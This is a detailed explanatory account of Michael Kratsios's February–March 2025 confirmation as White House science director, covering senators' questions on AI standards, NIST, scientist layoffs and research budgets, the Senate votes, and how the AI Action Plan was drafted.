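# Michael Kratsios's Confirmation as White House Science and Technology Director, February to March 2025

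## The office, the nominee and the Senate vote

Michael Kratsios is an American technology official who became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in March 2025. The US Senate confirmed him on 25 March by 74 votes to 25, two months into President Donald Trump's second term. Kratsios had worked at OSTP during Trump's first term, rising to US Chief Technology Officer, and had spent most of the years since at Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. His nomination reached the Senate while the administration was cutting staff at federal science agencies and beginning work on a national AI policy, the AI Action Plan, which it published that July. Senators asked him about both, but how much his answers matter depends a good deal on the powers of an OSTP director.

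### The office and its limits

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), part of the Executive Office of the President, advises the president on science and technology. It also coordinates the agencies that fund or carry out research, largely through the National Science and Technology Council. It is a small office. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, cited reports that it had 35 staff in July 2017, down from 135 under the previous administration, and 58 by April 2019. More than half of the staff in Trump's first term were fellows or people on loan from elsewhere. Kratsios answered that OSTP's limited budget made such borrowing essential. The exchange appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025), the printed record of his confirmation hearing, which also contains his written answers to questions senators submitted afterwards.

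The director does not command the agencies or set their budgets. When Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked whether he would oppose the firing of government AI experts, Kratsios wrote that "OSTP does not have hiring power over government agencies." The president and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decide how much to request for each agency, and Congress decides how much to appropriate. OSTP influences priorities within those totals. Kratsios told the committee that the priorities he issued in the first term led the government to double its research spending on AI and quantum technology, though that is his own account and Congress had to approve the money. He could not guarantee any scientist's post or any agency's funding, but he could promise to argue for them inside the White House, which is closer to what several Democrats wanted from him.

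Much of the questioning about AI concerned an agency outside OSTP, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks. It also housed the AI Safety Institute, which was created under President Biden to test advanced AI models and which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the time of the hearing, NIST was expecting layoffs. Some probationary employees had already heard that they would lose their jobs, according to press reports cited in *OSTP Director Nominee Talks Federal Layoffs and R&D Strategy* (Zhang, 2025).

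An OSTP director often also serves as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, known informally as the science adviser. The director needs a Senate vote, but the president can appoint the science adviser without one. *Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D* (McKenzie, 2024) notes that one person need not hold both posts: Arati Prabhakar, Biden's director at the time, was also science adviser, while Kelvin Droegemeier, the last director of Trump's first term, was not. Trump announced in December 2024 that Kratsios would hold both.

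### The January 2025 AI order

The difference between the two titles matters because of an executive order that Trump signed on 23 January 2025, the day after he formally nominated Kratsios. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), sets a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Its preamble calls for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas."

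Trump repealed Biden's main AI order of October 2023 in a separate order on 20 January 2025, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* notes. In his AI order three days later, he instructed three officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, as far as the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise two of its memoranda, on how agencies use and buy AI, to fit the new policy. Neither NIST nor the AI Safety Institute appears in the order, so the institute's future remained open.

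The same three officials had 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an action plan and submit it to the president. They were the science adviser, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom the press called Trump's "AI and crypto czar") and the national security adviser. They had to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy advisers, the OMB director and the heads of any agencies the science adviser and the national security adviser thought relevant.

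The OSTP director is not on that list, but Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, said at the hearing that Trump had directed OSTP to develop the plan. Kratsios repeatedly said in written answers that the president had given the task to "the OSTP Director and the National Security Advisor," which gives the wrong title for his own role and omits Sacks. The distinction makes little practical difference if one person is both OSTP director and science adviser, but legally it means that the plan did not depend on the Senate. Had the vote failed, Trump could have kept Kratsios as science adviser and had him write the plan anyway.

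Whether Kratsios was already science adviser before the vote is unclear. In his biographical questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote that in 2025 Trump had "appointed" him science adviser and "nominated" him as OSTP director, which suggests the appointment had already been made. Yet at the hearing on 25 February, he said he had "observed" the layoffs "from the outside" and spoke of working on the plan only "if confirmed." He also said he would sell his shares in an AI company if confirmed, which would be odd if he was already advising the president on AI. Most likely, he had been formally appointed but had not started work, though neither document gives a starting date. Either way, work on the plan was under way before he was confirmed. OSTP had asked for public comments on it by 15 March, ten days before the Senate voted.

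### From Thiel Capital to Scale AI

Kratsios graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics and worked in finance before entering government. He worked first at Barclays and then, from 2010, at Clarium Capital Management, a hedge fund where he became chief compliance officer and later chief financial officer. From 2014 to 2017 he was principal and chief of staff at Thiel Capital, the firm of the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel.

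Kratsios joined OSTP in 2017 as deputy US Chief Technology Officer. Trump had not yet installed a director, and Nextgov's *Senate confirms Michael Kratsios to lead White House tech office* (2025) describes Kratsios as the office's de facto head at the time. Trump nominated him as Chief Technology Officer in March 2019. The Senate approved him that year by unanimous consent, according to his questionnaire, or by voice vote, according to FedScoop. Neither method records how individual senators voted, so the 2025 vote was the first roll call on him.

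Of Kratsios's work in those years, the February 2019 executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, bears most on the later job. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, credited him with a very important role in it. Kratsios told Young that it was the first order on AI that any president had signed. He said its core was that the whole government should work towards American leadership in research, in regulation that lets AI companies grow, in training workers and in dealings with like-minded countries. The order also promoted federal technical standards as a way of getting industry to adopt AI, a point that Democrats quoted back to him approvingly. Congress wrote the initiative into law in 2020, so he came to the 2025 hearing with an AI policy that both parties had already endorsed.

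In 2020 he also became acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, overseeing a research budget he put at $60 billion. He left government in January 2021 and joined Scale AI that March.

His questionnaire gives two different years for his departure from Scale AI. The list of positions has him there from 2021 to 2025, and he wrote that he had worked there "for the past four years," but the section on conflicts of interest says twice that he left on 17 January 2024. That year is almost certainly a mistake for 2025. Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024), published on 23 December, still called him the company's managing director, and 17 January 2025 was the Friday before Trump's inauguration, a natural day for an incoming official to resign.

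### Shares, cryptocurrency and the data workers

Kratsios told the committee that he held equity and options in Scale AI, as well as bitcoin and ethereum. He promised to sell these holdings if confirmed and to follow the recusal rules in his ethics agreement. He also disclosed that he was a defendant in a proposed class action filed in December 2024 against a former employer, which he did not name. The plaintiffs alleged that their classification as independent contractors violated California labor law.

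Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Kratsios in writing what he had done as managing director of Scale AI to see that workers were fairly paid and kept safe. The company relies on independent contractors, often called "taskers," to review and label the data that train AI models. Cantwell cited an August 2023 *Washington Post* report alleging that the company's operation in the Philippines had paid workers late, cancelled payments and paid less than the minimum wage. She also cited American lawsuits, one of which claimed that workers had to view images of murders and assaults on children without proper safeguards, and said that several whistleblowers had complained to her office about pay.

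He answered both questions with the same sentence, saying he "did not work on the part of the business" that dealt with taskers, whom Scale AI calls contributors. When asked how sending such work to countries with weak labor protections fit with American leadership in AI, he repeated the sentence and added that he would encourage "responsible supply-chain practices." The last question was whether he would press for fair standards for AI workers, and he said he was committed to policies that protect them.

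Kratsios's reply may well be accurate. A managing director hired for his knowledge of government need not have run the labeling operation, and nothing Cantwell cited accused him personally. But the reply was narrow. Cantwell had asked what he did about the workers, and he told her that he was not in that part of the company without saying what he had known about it. Elsewhere in his questionnaire, when describing his fitness to run a large organization, he wrote that the Scale AI job had required "overseeing complex operational and strategic decisions" and managing large budgets. Cantwell still voted for him at every stage.

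### Letters of support

Cruz put seventeen letters into the hearing record. Some came from trade associations for software, semiconductors, drones and telecommunications, and from two quantum industry groups. The presidents of Carnegie Mellon University, the Association of American Universities and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities also wrote, at a time when universities stood to lose heavily from cuts to federal research. Conservative organizations, including Heritage Action, American Compass and Americans for Tax Reform, signed two of the letters.

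Another letter came from founders, investors and technologists. Its signatories included Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Jennifer Pahlka, who had been a deputy chief technology officer in an earlier administration, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and then its head of policy. Signing such a letter takes little effort, and most of the signatories would have business with OSTP whoever ran it. Still, the letters suggest that no organized part of the technology industry or the research universities wanted to fight the nomination.

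### The votes

Trump announced his choice of Kratsios on 22 December 2024, along with other science and technology appointments, including that of Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as senior policy adviser for AI at OSTP. He formally nominated Kratsios on 22 January 2025. The Commerce Committee held a hearing on 25 February for Kratsios and Mark Meador, a nominee to the Federal Trade Commission.

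On 12 March the committee approved Kratsios by 24 votes to 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Approves 14 Bills and Advances Two Nominations*). The four opponents were all Democrats: Schatz, Edward Markey of Massachusetts, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware (Hill Heat, 2025). Nine Democrats joined the Republicans in favor. Two days later John Barrasso, the Republican whip, filed for cloture, the motion that ends debate and forces a final vote.

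On 25 March, the Senate agreed to cloture by 73 to 25 shortly before 1 p.m. and confirmed Kratsios by 74 to 25 that afternoon. The extra vote came from John Hoeven, a North Dakota Republican who had missed the first roll call. Alex Padilla of California missed both. The roll call in the Congressional Record (2025) shows that both senators from nine states voted against confirmation: Connecticut (Murphy and Blumenthal), Hawaii (Schatz and Hirono), Maryland (Van Hollen and Alsobrooks), Massachusetts (Warren and Markey), New Jersey (Kim and Booker), New York (Schumer and Gillibrand), Oregon (Wyden and Merkley), Rhode Island (Whitehouse and Reed) and Vermont (Welch and Sanders). The other seven opponents were Blunt Rochester, Peters, Kaine, Smith, Murray, Schiff and Ossoff.

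All 25 votes against Kratsios came from the Democratic caucus, including its leader, Chuck Schumer. The White House's *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director* (2025) has a fair headline for the Senate as a whole, but Democrats and the independents who caucus with them split 21 for and 25 against. He still received far more support from the caucus than Trump's other science nominees were getting. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) shows that on the same day the Senate confirmed Jayanta Bhattacharya to lead the National Institutes of Health by 53 to 47 and Martin Makary to lead the Food and Drug Administration by 56 to 44.

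Any explanation of why the 25 senators voted no is mostly guesswork, because the Congressional Record prints no speech about Kratsios beside either roll call. Some of their earlier questions to him offer a hint. Blunt Rochester and Gary Peters of Michigan had challenged him at the hearing over the firing of government scientists, Schatz had asked him to protect such staff, and Markey had sent him 21 written questions, most of them about the harms of AI and its effects on workers. Peters had voted for Kratsios in committee, then voted against him on the floor thirteen days later. But Cantwell, Klobuchar and Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin had raised the same complaints about layoffs and research budgets, got much the same answers, and voted yes.

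## What Kratsios told the Senate, and where senators disagreed

Senators in both parties wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Cruz opened the hearing by holding up Majorana 1, a Microsoft quantum computing chip, and then handed it to Cantwell. Axios' *Key Trump tech nominees face Congress* (2025) describes the gesture as a show of that shared aim. Senators disagreed about how far American leadership depends on public money and government scientists, and about what the government should test AI systems for.

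### Kratsios's case

In his prepared *Statement of Michael J.K. Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios called China America's "most formidable technological and scientific competitor" and pointed to Chinese progress in nuclear fusion, quantum technology and autonomous systems. He said the country that leads in these fields and in AI will define the future global order. He proposed to "double down" on a "free-market approach to scientific discovery," which he described as combining the strengths of government, industry and academia.

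Kratsios explained his reasoning when Andy Kim asked whether the country spends enough on basic science. He argued that authoritarian governments put too much money into the wrong research and too little into the right research because officials who try to "be God for the day" cannot know where it should go. He said America leads in chips and algorithms because it has avoided that mistake. This argument is in tension with his pride in having steered federal money towards AI and quantum technology in Trump's first term.

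Kratsios described four jobs for the government, which Nextgov's *OSTP director nominee promises to center 'American leadership' in emerging tech work* calls the pillars of his ideal strategy. He explained them most fully to Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican. He said the government should pay for early research that companies do not yet have a reason to fund, and remove regulations that hold new technology back. It should also train both the scientists who make discoveries and the workers who will use them, and work with allies so that they adopt American technology rather than Chinese technology. He told Todd Young that he wanted American AI to become the "default AI of the world," and told Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican worried about European rules, that he would work with like-minded countries to prevent "regulatory fragmentation."

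John Curtis of Utah asked what Chinese leadership in technology would mean for national security. Kratsios replied that inventing the technology was only part of the task. He said the United States led in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but it would be "a shame" if the military and the intelligence agencies did not use them.

### Promote and protect

Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what stood in the way of continued American leadership in AI. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivaled leading American ones and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Schmitt did not believe the figure, but he said the release had shattered assumptions about how far ahead the United States was.

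Kratsios answered that the biggest obstacle was carrying out a "promote and protect strategy" effectively. He thought the strategy was sound. Protecting means denying rivals access to American technology. The government can restrict exports of high-end chips, he said, but if it does not enforce the restrictions and Chinese buyers still get the chips, it is "not actually protecting well." Promotion can also fail if research money does not go to the biggest and hardest problems.

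Kratsios's case for stricter enforcement is partly persuasive, since export controls that smugglers can evade mostly burden honest sellers. But he did not address how much of DeepSeek's progress came from restricted chips and how much from better methods, and stricter enforcement can only help with the chips. He also did not say what was wrong with current enforcement, which is the Commerce Department's job rather than OSTP's.

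Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, raised a different risk in his written questions. China had used cheap financing to spread Huawei's telecommunications equipment abroad, and he expected it to do the same with language models, which foreign governments might then build into their tax, health and benefits services. Export controls do little to prevent this. Kratsios wrote that he would work with America's development agencies on a strategy to support exports of "strategically important American technology," expanding promotion beyond domestic research to include foreign sales.

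### What should NIST measure?

Cruz said Biden officials had misused a 2020 law to write AI standards for "supposed" risks such as bias and misinformation, and that testing standards had become "a Trojan horse for progressive social policies." He asked Kratsios how the Biden administration had departed from the strategy of Trump's first term.

Zhang noted that Kratsios did not respond to the accusation. Kratsios instead said that each agency's part in an AI strategy should match its mission. He said NIST had a "long bipartisan history" in measurement science and should keep to that. For AI, this means developing reliable ways to measure models' abilities and faults.

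Kratsios used the same idea to answer Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat with nearly the opposite worry. Rosen, who described herself as the Senate's only former computer programmer, feared that DeepSeek's models could extract sensitive data from users and that other developers could copy flaws in its open code. She asked how he would work with companies to set minimum security requirements for American models. He replied that the government first had to support the science of testing. He recalled that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Senate about two years earlier that the methods needed to evaluate models did not yet exist, and said that NIST was a good place to develop them.

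Rosen had asked about minimum requirements, and Kratsios did not say how secure a model must be or what would happen to one that fell short. He was right that the government cannot sensibly require a model to pass a test that nobody knows how to run, but a way to measure security would not settle either question.

Kratsios's written answers, most of which also appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), are somewhat more detailed. Cantwell, who had introduced a bill on the subject, asked whether he supported standards and testing for the most advanced AI models. He wrote that "in general" he did, provided they came "without imposing excessive regulatory burdens." When Sullivan asked about priorities for federal AI research, Kratsios named the measurement science behind testing language models.

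Klobuchar and Schatz each asked how Kratsios would build on his earlier support for AI standards, and he sent them almost the same paragraph. Only his answer to Klobuchar included the condition that standards help "when not overly burdensome." She had mentioned her bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, to improve testing of AI used in critical infrastructure, while Schatz had mentioned no bill. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but it fits the rest of what Kratsios said, which was more supportive of standards than of laws that might impose them. He agreed, however, to work on a "light-touch" legislative framework when Thune asked.

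John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked how AI could be both innovative and secure while the administration was removing regulations. Kratsios replied that he saw no "inherent tradeoff" and would keep the security standards that AI systems need. He also promised more technical standards and "non-regulatory guidance," arguing that people will not adopt systems they do not trust. The argument has some force because companies have their own reasons to want trusted products, but it is weaker when the person harmed is not the customer, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software.

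Both Cruz and Cantwell could accept this position, largely because Kratsios did not say which faults NIST should measure. With seconds left on her clock, Tammy Baldwin asked what guardrails he wanted for AI in health care. He talked about drug discovery and hospital operations but named no guardrails.

### The AI Safety Institute and bias

Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked in writing whether Congress should give the AI Safety Institute the job of promoting exports and have it independently evaluate American and foreign models for "security threats, political bias, and censorship." He then asked for Kratsios's overall vision for the institute. Kratsios gave almost the same answer to both questions, saying he would work with the Commerce Department to "better assess" the institute and help chart a path forward.

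Cruz objected to federal work on bias in AI, but Sheehy, a fellow Republican on his committee, suggested that a federal body test for one kind of bias. Limiting NIST to measurement science would not settle who is right, since researchers can try to measure political slant just as they can measure whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently.

Markey pressed the point about discrimination in his written questions. Kratsios answered 12 of the senator's 21 questions by referring to the coming AI Action Plan. Those 12 included whether biased AI is a problem and whether companies must check their systems for discrimination before and after release. On those checks, Kratsios added that testing and evaluation are "key components of any AI strategy." Markey also asked him to maintain NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which measures how well face recognition systems perform, including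 across different groups of people. Kratsios again referred to the plan and said he would learn more about NIST's programs.

Kratsios could have said that the face recognition program was already doing the kind of measurement he had told Cruz and Rosen NIST should do. Saying so would not have committed the administration to any new policy. A nominee has good reason not to announce a plan's contents while the public is still commenting on it, but that reason applies less to a program already under way.

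Lisa Blunt Rochester got a more direct reply. She spoke right after Cruz at the hearing, according to Akin Gump's *Kratsios and Meador Confirmation Hearing Focuses on AI, Spectrum and Big Tech* (2025), and said she would ask in writing whether AI is biased. Kratsios wrote that AI systems can produce "inconsistent results" because of flaws in their design or unrepresentative training data, and that engineers should design each system for its specific use. This fairly describes two common causes of bias, though he avoided the word, and it leaves the remedy to developers. He did not answer her question about whether OSTP would put resources into the problem.

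Senator Gary Peters asked whether Kratsios still supported an order from Trump's first term that required agencies to publish lists of the ways they use AI. Kratsios did, but he suggested sorting the lists so that important uses would not get lost among trivial ones. Peters assumed he meant sorting by risk, with autonomous lethal weapons at one end and truck maintenance at the other. Kratsios preferred "impact," meaning how much a system improves a service. When Peters asked in writing how to judge impact, Kratsios listed the scale of the problem, the size of the benefit, feasibility, and fit with the agency's mission and national priorities. None of these criteria measures harm, so a list sorted by them could put a dangerous system near the bottom if it brought little benefit.

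No senator asked Kratsios, aloud or in writing, whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Apart from Peters's mention of weapons, Sullivan came closest when he complained that Vice President Kamala Harris had stretched the term "existential threat" to cover bias and disinformation. Sullivan then asked about guidance to industry and American competitiveness, and Kratsios said he favored a risk-based approach specific to each use and sector.

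### Money for research

The sharpest questions about money concerned the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. The press had reported that the administration was considering cutting the NSF's annual budget by up to 66 percent. Baldwin called such a cut a "disastrous step backward" and asked whether it would be wise. Kratsios said he would leave the total to the president and OMB. He said it mattered more to spend the money on the right priorities, as OSTP had done under tight budgets in the first term. When Baldwin asked whether he would rule out a 66 percent cut, he again deferred to the president and OMB.

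Setting priorities carefully can make up for a tight budget but hardly for a two-thirds cut. Cantwell told Kratsios she did not want to hear him praise the NSF's work and later find that he had agreed to "take a meat cleaver" to it. He promised to make sure scientists' views reached the president. She replied that he "sounded more like a politician than a science guy."

In written follow-up questions, she noted that universities, including part of the University of Washington, were already pausing offers to doctoral students, and asked whether cutting the NSF by two-thirds would advance American leadership. Kratsios replied that the administration had not yet sent Congress a budget request. When she asked him to protect the agency from indiscriminate cuts, he said that it had received record funding while he was Chief Technology Officer and that his research agenda would include NSF funding,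 but he did not say how much.

Kratsios gave his clearest support for basic research in an answer to Sullivan, who had asked about mathematics, physics and other fields on which AI depends and had not mentioned cuts. He wrote that he would "champion support for fundamental science at agencies like NSF and DOE" (the Department of Energy). He was cautious with Republicans as well as Democrats. Young, who had led Republican work on the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories and authorizes research spending, asked him to honor existing agreements with chipmakers. Kratsios deferred to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

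Kim questioned the free-market approach itself. Kratsios had told him that the federal government paid for more than half of American research and development around the time of the Second World War, that its share had since fallen sharply, and that this was "a good thing for the country" because companies were producing great innovations. Kim was asking specifically about basic research, of which he said the government still funds about 40 percent and the private sector 37 percent. Companies spend heavily on developing products but have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors can also use. Kratsios had acknowledged this when he made early research the first of his four jobs for government.

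Kim then turned to the achievements in Kratsios's opening statement: splitting the atom, landing on the Moon, the transistor and the integrated circuit. He said much of that work had relied on government research money or, for early microchips, on the government as a buyer. The transistor is the weakest example, since it came from Bell Labs, a private laboratory, but the atomic bomb and the Moon landing were government programs. Kim warned against moving too far towards research driven "solely" by profit. He yielded his time, and Kratsios did not respond. Kratsios's definition of the free-market approach includes government, so he could have accepted Kim's history without giving up his argument. The remaining question was how much the government should spend, and Kratsios would not name a figure.

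### The dismissed scientists

A week before the hearing, the NSF dismissed about a tenth of its staff. The American Institute of Physics's *The Week of Feb 24, 2025* (2025) gives the agency's count as 170 people, of whom 86 were probationary employees and 84 were experts on part-time contracts. House Science Committee Democrats' *Committee Leaders Lofgren and Stevens Statement on NSF Employee Firings by DOGE* (2025) counts 168 and blames the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk.

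Blunt Rochester asked Kratsios whether mass firings of scientists and engineers could cause the United States to lose ground to China. He answered that it was "common sense" for a new administration to assess "the team that you have on the field." He added that, as far as he could tell from the outside, the dismissals ran across all agencies and were not aimed at science.

Peters objected that agencies had fired people on probation without assessing them. That group included strong performers who were on probation only because they had just been promoted. "Congratulations, you did a great job. You are now fired," he said. He asked Kratsios to say that this does not work in science. Kratsios said yes, and that he would bring scientific and technical advice to any such decisions he was involved in in future.

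Peters made the stronger argument in this exchange. Kratsios's observation that the cuts ran across every agency suggests a general reduction rather than a judgment of individual employees, though a president may well want to review the workforce he inherits. Kratsios's promise also applied only if he was involved. Harvey (2025), in *Trump's pick for top science adviser defends widespread layoffs*, wrote that he "didn't flinch" at the questions, while FedScoop's *OSTP nominee Michael Kratsios sidesteps tech workforce questions* described him as avoiding them. Both descriptions fit because he readily defended the president's right to dismiss people but would not discuss how agencies had chosen whom to dismiss.

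The layoffs also threatened Kratsios's plans for AI, because NIST needed qualified staff to develop the missing methods for testing models. Schatz asked whether he would push for NIST to hire or rehire AI experts, and Kratsios promised only to assess its efforts and see that it had "the necessary expertise and resources." Hickenlooper asked what message the layoffs sent to young scientists. Kratsios replied with a paragraph on the importance of science education and did not mention the layoffs.

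### State rules

Moreno asked whether California should decide which cars people in Ohio can buy. Kratsios said he was not very familiar with that policy, but that it probably deserved a closer look. Moreno then suggested that the federal government should set national standards. Kratsios agreed and gave privacy as an example. He said that without a federal privacy law, states create a "patchwork" that is not best for industry or consumers.

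The Senate Commerce Committee's printed record contains no question to Kratsios about state AI laws, and his answer to Moreno was not a commitment to preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, in AI. The same reasoning could apply to AI, and he might well have said so if asked. But on privacy, he complained that Congress had failed to pass a federal law. Someone can hold that view and still oppose blocking state laws while there is no federal law to replace them.

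### How science groups judged the testimony

The science groups were cautious. *Senate Commerce Committee Moves OSTP Director Nomination to Full Senate* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, reported that Kratsios considered the firings "a necessary and important step" and would follow the president on the NSF's budget. The two university associations that endorsed him wrote their letters before the hearing, so the letters don't reflect what they thought of his answers.

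The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Statement on Michael Kratsios' OSTP Hearing*, issued the next day, was friendlier. The federation found "encouragement" in his words and his record and expected to work constructively with him. It also said the country must not give up federal investment in research, the training of new scientists, or expert advice for policymakers. Democrats had spent much of the hearing warning that the administration was cutting research funding and driving out the experts who advise policymakers. The federation did not directly mention the layoffs or the proposed NSF cut, perhaps because it expected to need Kratsios's help with both.

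## How the AI Action Plan was drafted, and by whom

Kratsios answered many of the senators' written questions by pointing to the coming AI Action Plan. The White House published it on 23 July 2025, four months after the Senate confirmed him. Kratsios was one of three officials who signed it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OSTP in April and left in August, says he did most of the drafting.

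### The request for comments

OSTP began by asking the public for ideas through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which appeared in the Federal Register on 6 February, two weeks after the January 2025 AI order. Kratsios was still waiting for his hearing, so Lynne Parker, OSTP's principal deputy director, spoke for the office in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025).

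IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the Federal Register's count of replies had passed 8,700 by 18 March, three days after the deadline. NITRD, the federal computing-research office that gathered the replies with OSTP, reported a final total of 10,068.

Tech Brew (2025) listed Paul McCartney, New York governor Kathy Hochul and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who had written or co-signed comments. The law firm Mintz (2025) identified two recurring subjects, the use of copyrighted work to train AI models and federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI wanted developers to be free to train on copyrighted work, while McCartney had joined hundreds of other artists in asking the administration not to weaken copyright. Mark Kennedy wanted research on interpretability and on aligning AI with human values, as well as cooperation with other countries' AI safety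 institutes.

Ball said he read many of the replies and found a small share extremely useful, especially some detailed proposals on power for data centers. Dairy farmers' groups raised points he would never have considered. He wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he had too few recommendations he felt sure of.

### Who signed, who directed and who wrote

Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Kratsios signed as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, not as OSTP director. The document does not name Krishnan or Ball.

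On the day of publication, Ball credited the plan to its three signatories in his newsletter post, Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*. After he left, he said in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that OSTP "held the pen" and that he personally held it for the vast majority of the process. This gave him influence, because the drafter decides what to do when two agencies want different wording. But he also said, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, that he was "not the single author" and had checked his way of working with his superiors. Ball benefits from this account, but it describes an ordinary arrangement in which a staff member drafts the text and senior officials approve it and answer for it.

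Ball joined OSTP in mid-April, according to MeriTalk, and he told Statecraft that by late April the draft was about 75 percent the same as the published plan. That is very fast for a document with more than 90 recommendations. He said he had done most of his research before he entered government, and OSTP may also have had material ready for him. He did not say who was writing the plan between late January and his arrival.

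Kratsios directed the work. He first approached Ball about a job before the inauguration, and OSTP then needed months to find a way to hire him on its small budget. A week after publication, Kratsios discussed the plan at a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He says in the transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (CSIS, 2025), that he worked on the January order during the presidential transition. Trump's advisers debated whether to commission another AI strategy and decided that they wanted a list of actions. So when Kratsios told senators in February that he would work on the plan "if confirmed," he had already helped decide what kind of document it would be. At CSIS, he also named Sacks among the officials Trump had told to write it, which he had not done in his written answers.

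Rubio, the secretary of state, signed as acting national security adviser. He had taken over that post only in May, when Mike Waltz left, so the first draft was largely complete before he had any formal responsibility for it. His main effect on the work may have been indirect, through his reorganization of the National Security Council staff in late May. Ball said that much of the staff's technology work then passed to OSTP, and that anything related to AI came to Ball himself.

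Sacks's role is less clear. He shared responsibility under the January order and signed the plan. His remark that "We've got to let the private sector cook," quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, fits the plan's approach to regulation. But neither Ball, speaking to Statecraft, nor Kratsios, speaking at CSIS, described what Sacks did. There is even less evidence about Krishnan, OSTP's senior policy adviser for AI. Ball thanked him, Kratsios and Sacks on leaving government, which suggests that they worked together but does not show which ideas or passages were Krishnan's.

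### From draft to publication

Ball spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree to the text, which he considered much harder than writing the first draft. The White House usually has all interested agencies discuss a whole policy together. Ball instead sent each agency only the sections that concerned it, which he compared to running 20 or perhaps 40 separate reviews at once. The Commerce Department saw nearly everything because it had so many of the tasks. Offices inside the White House received the full text about a month before publication, and the agencies at the very end.

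He worked this way because he feared that someone would leak an unpopular idea to kill it, and that hundreds of officials commenting on every page would remove the more interesting proposals. He also used AI models to simulate agencies' objections before he met their staff. In *Navigating AI Policy* by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), a podcast recorded on his last day, he said that agencies often wanted to be mentioned in every recommendation and that he had to settle the resulting turf disputes. The method was quick, but it meant that few people outside the White House could judge the plan as a whole before it came out.

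Trump presented the plan with Vice President JD Vance and five cabinet secretaries. The Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together technology investors and politicians, hosted the event with the *All-In* podcast, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Sacks is one of the podcast's presenters. The plan consists of recommendations, and Trump did not sign it. The same day, he signed three executive orders, on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers and exports of American AI. The orders do bind federal agencies, as IAPP pointed out.

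### The three parts of the plan

The plan's first part, on innovation, covers deregulation, freely downloadable AI models, the use of AI in government and industry, worker training, and research. In the second, on infrastructure, the administration proposed faster environmental permits for data centers, a stronger electricity grid, more chip factories, and training for electricians and other tradespeople. The third part deals with diplomacy and security, including exports, export controls, tests of powerful models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

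Each part has a series of objectives, with a short explanation and a list of actions, most of them assigned to named agencies. Ball said the agencies could carry out these actions with their existing money and legal powers. That made the plan more practical, but it left the senators' argument about research budgets unsettled. The National Science Foundation received new tasks but no promise about its funding.

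### Model testing, interpretability and control

The plan closely follows Kratsios's testimony on measurement science. NIST and other science agencies are to support research on measuring and evaluating AI models, and NIST is to publish guidelines that help agencies run their own tests. Kratsios explained at CSIS why this work is needed. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, he said, a biologist has to try to draw dangerous answers out of it, and nobody yet knows how to standardize that method or use it on a large scale.

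Kratsios had promised in his testimony only to "better assess" the AI Safety Institute, which had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by the time of the plan. The administration went well beyond that. Under the plan, CAISI leads the evaluation of frontier models, the most capable ones, for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also looks for hidden weaknesses in rivals' AI systems and tests Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Tim Sheehy had suggested much of this in his written questions, but the plan left out his suggestion that CAISI test American models for political bias.

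These tests depend on the cooperation of American developers. The plan does not require companies to submit models or meet a minimum level of security, so Jacky Rosen's question at the hearing remained unanswered. Brian Schatz got a better answer to his question about NIST's AI experts, because the plan makes recruiting leading AI researchers a priority for NIST, CAISI and other agencies.

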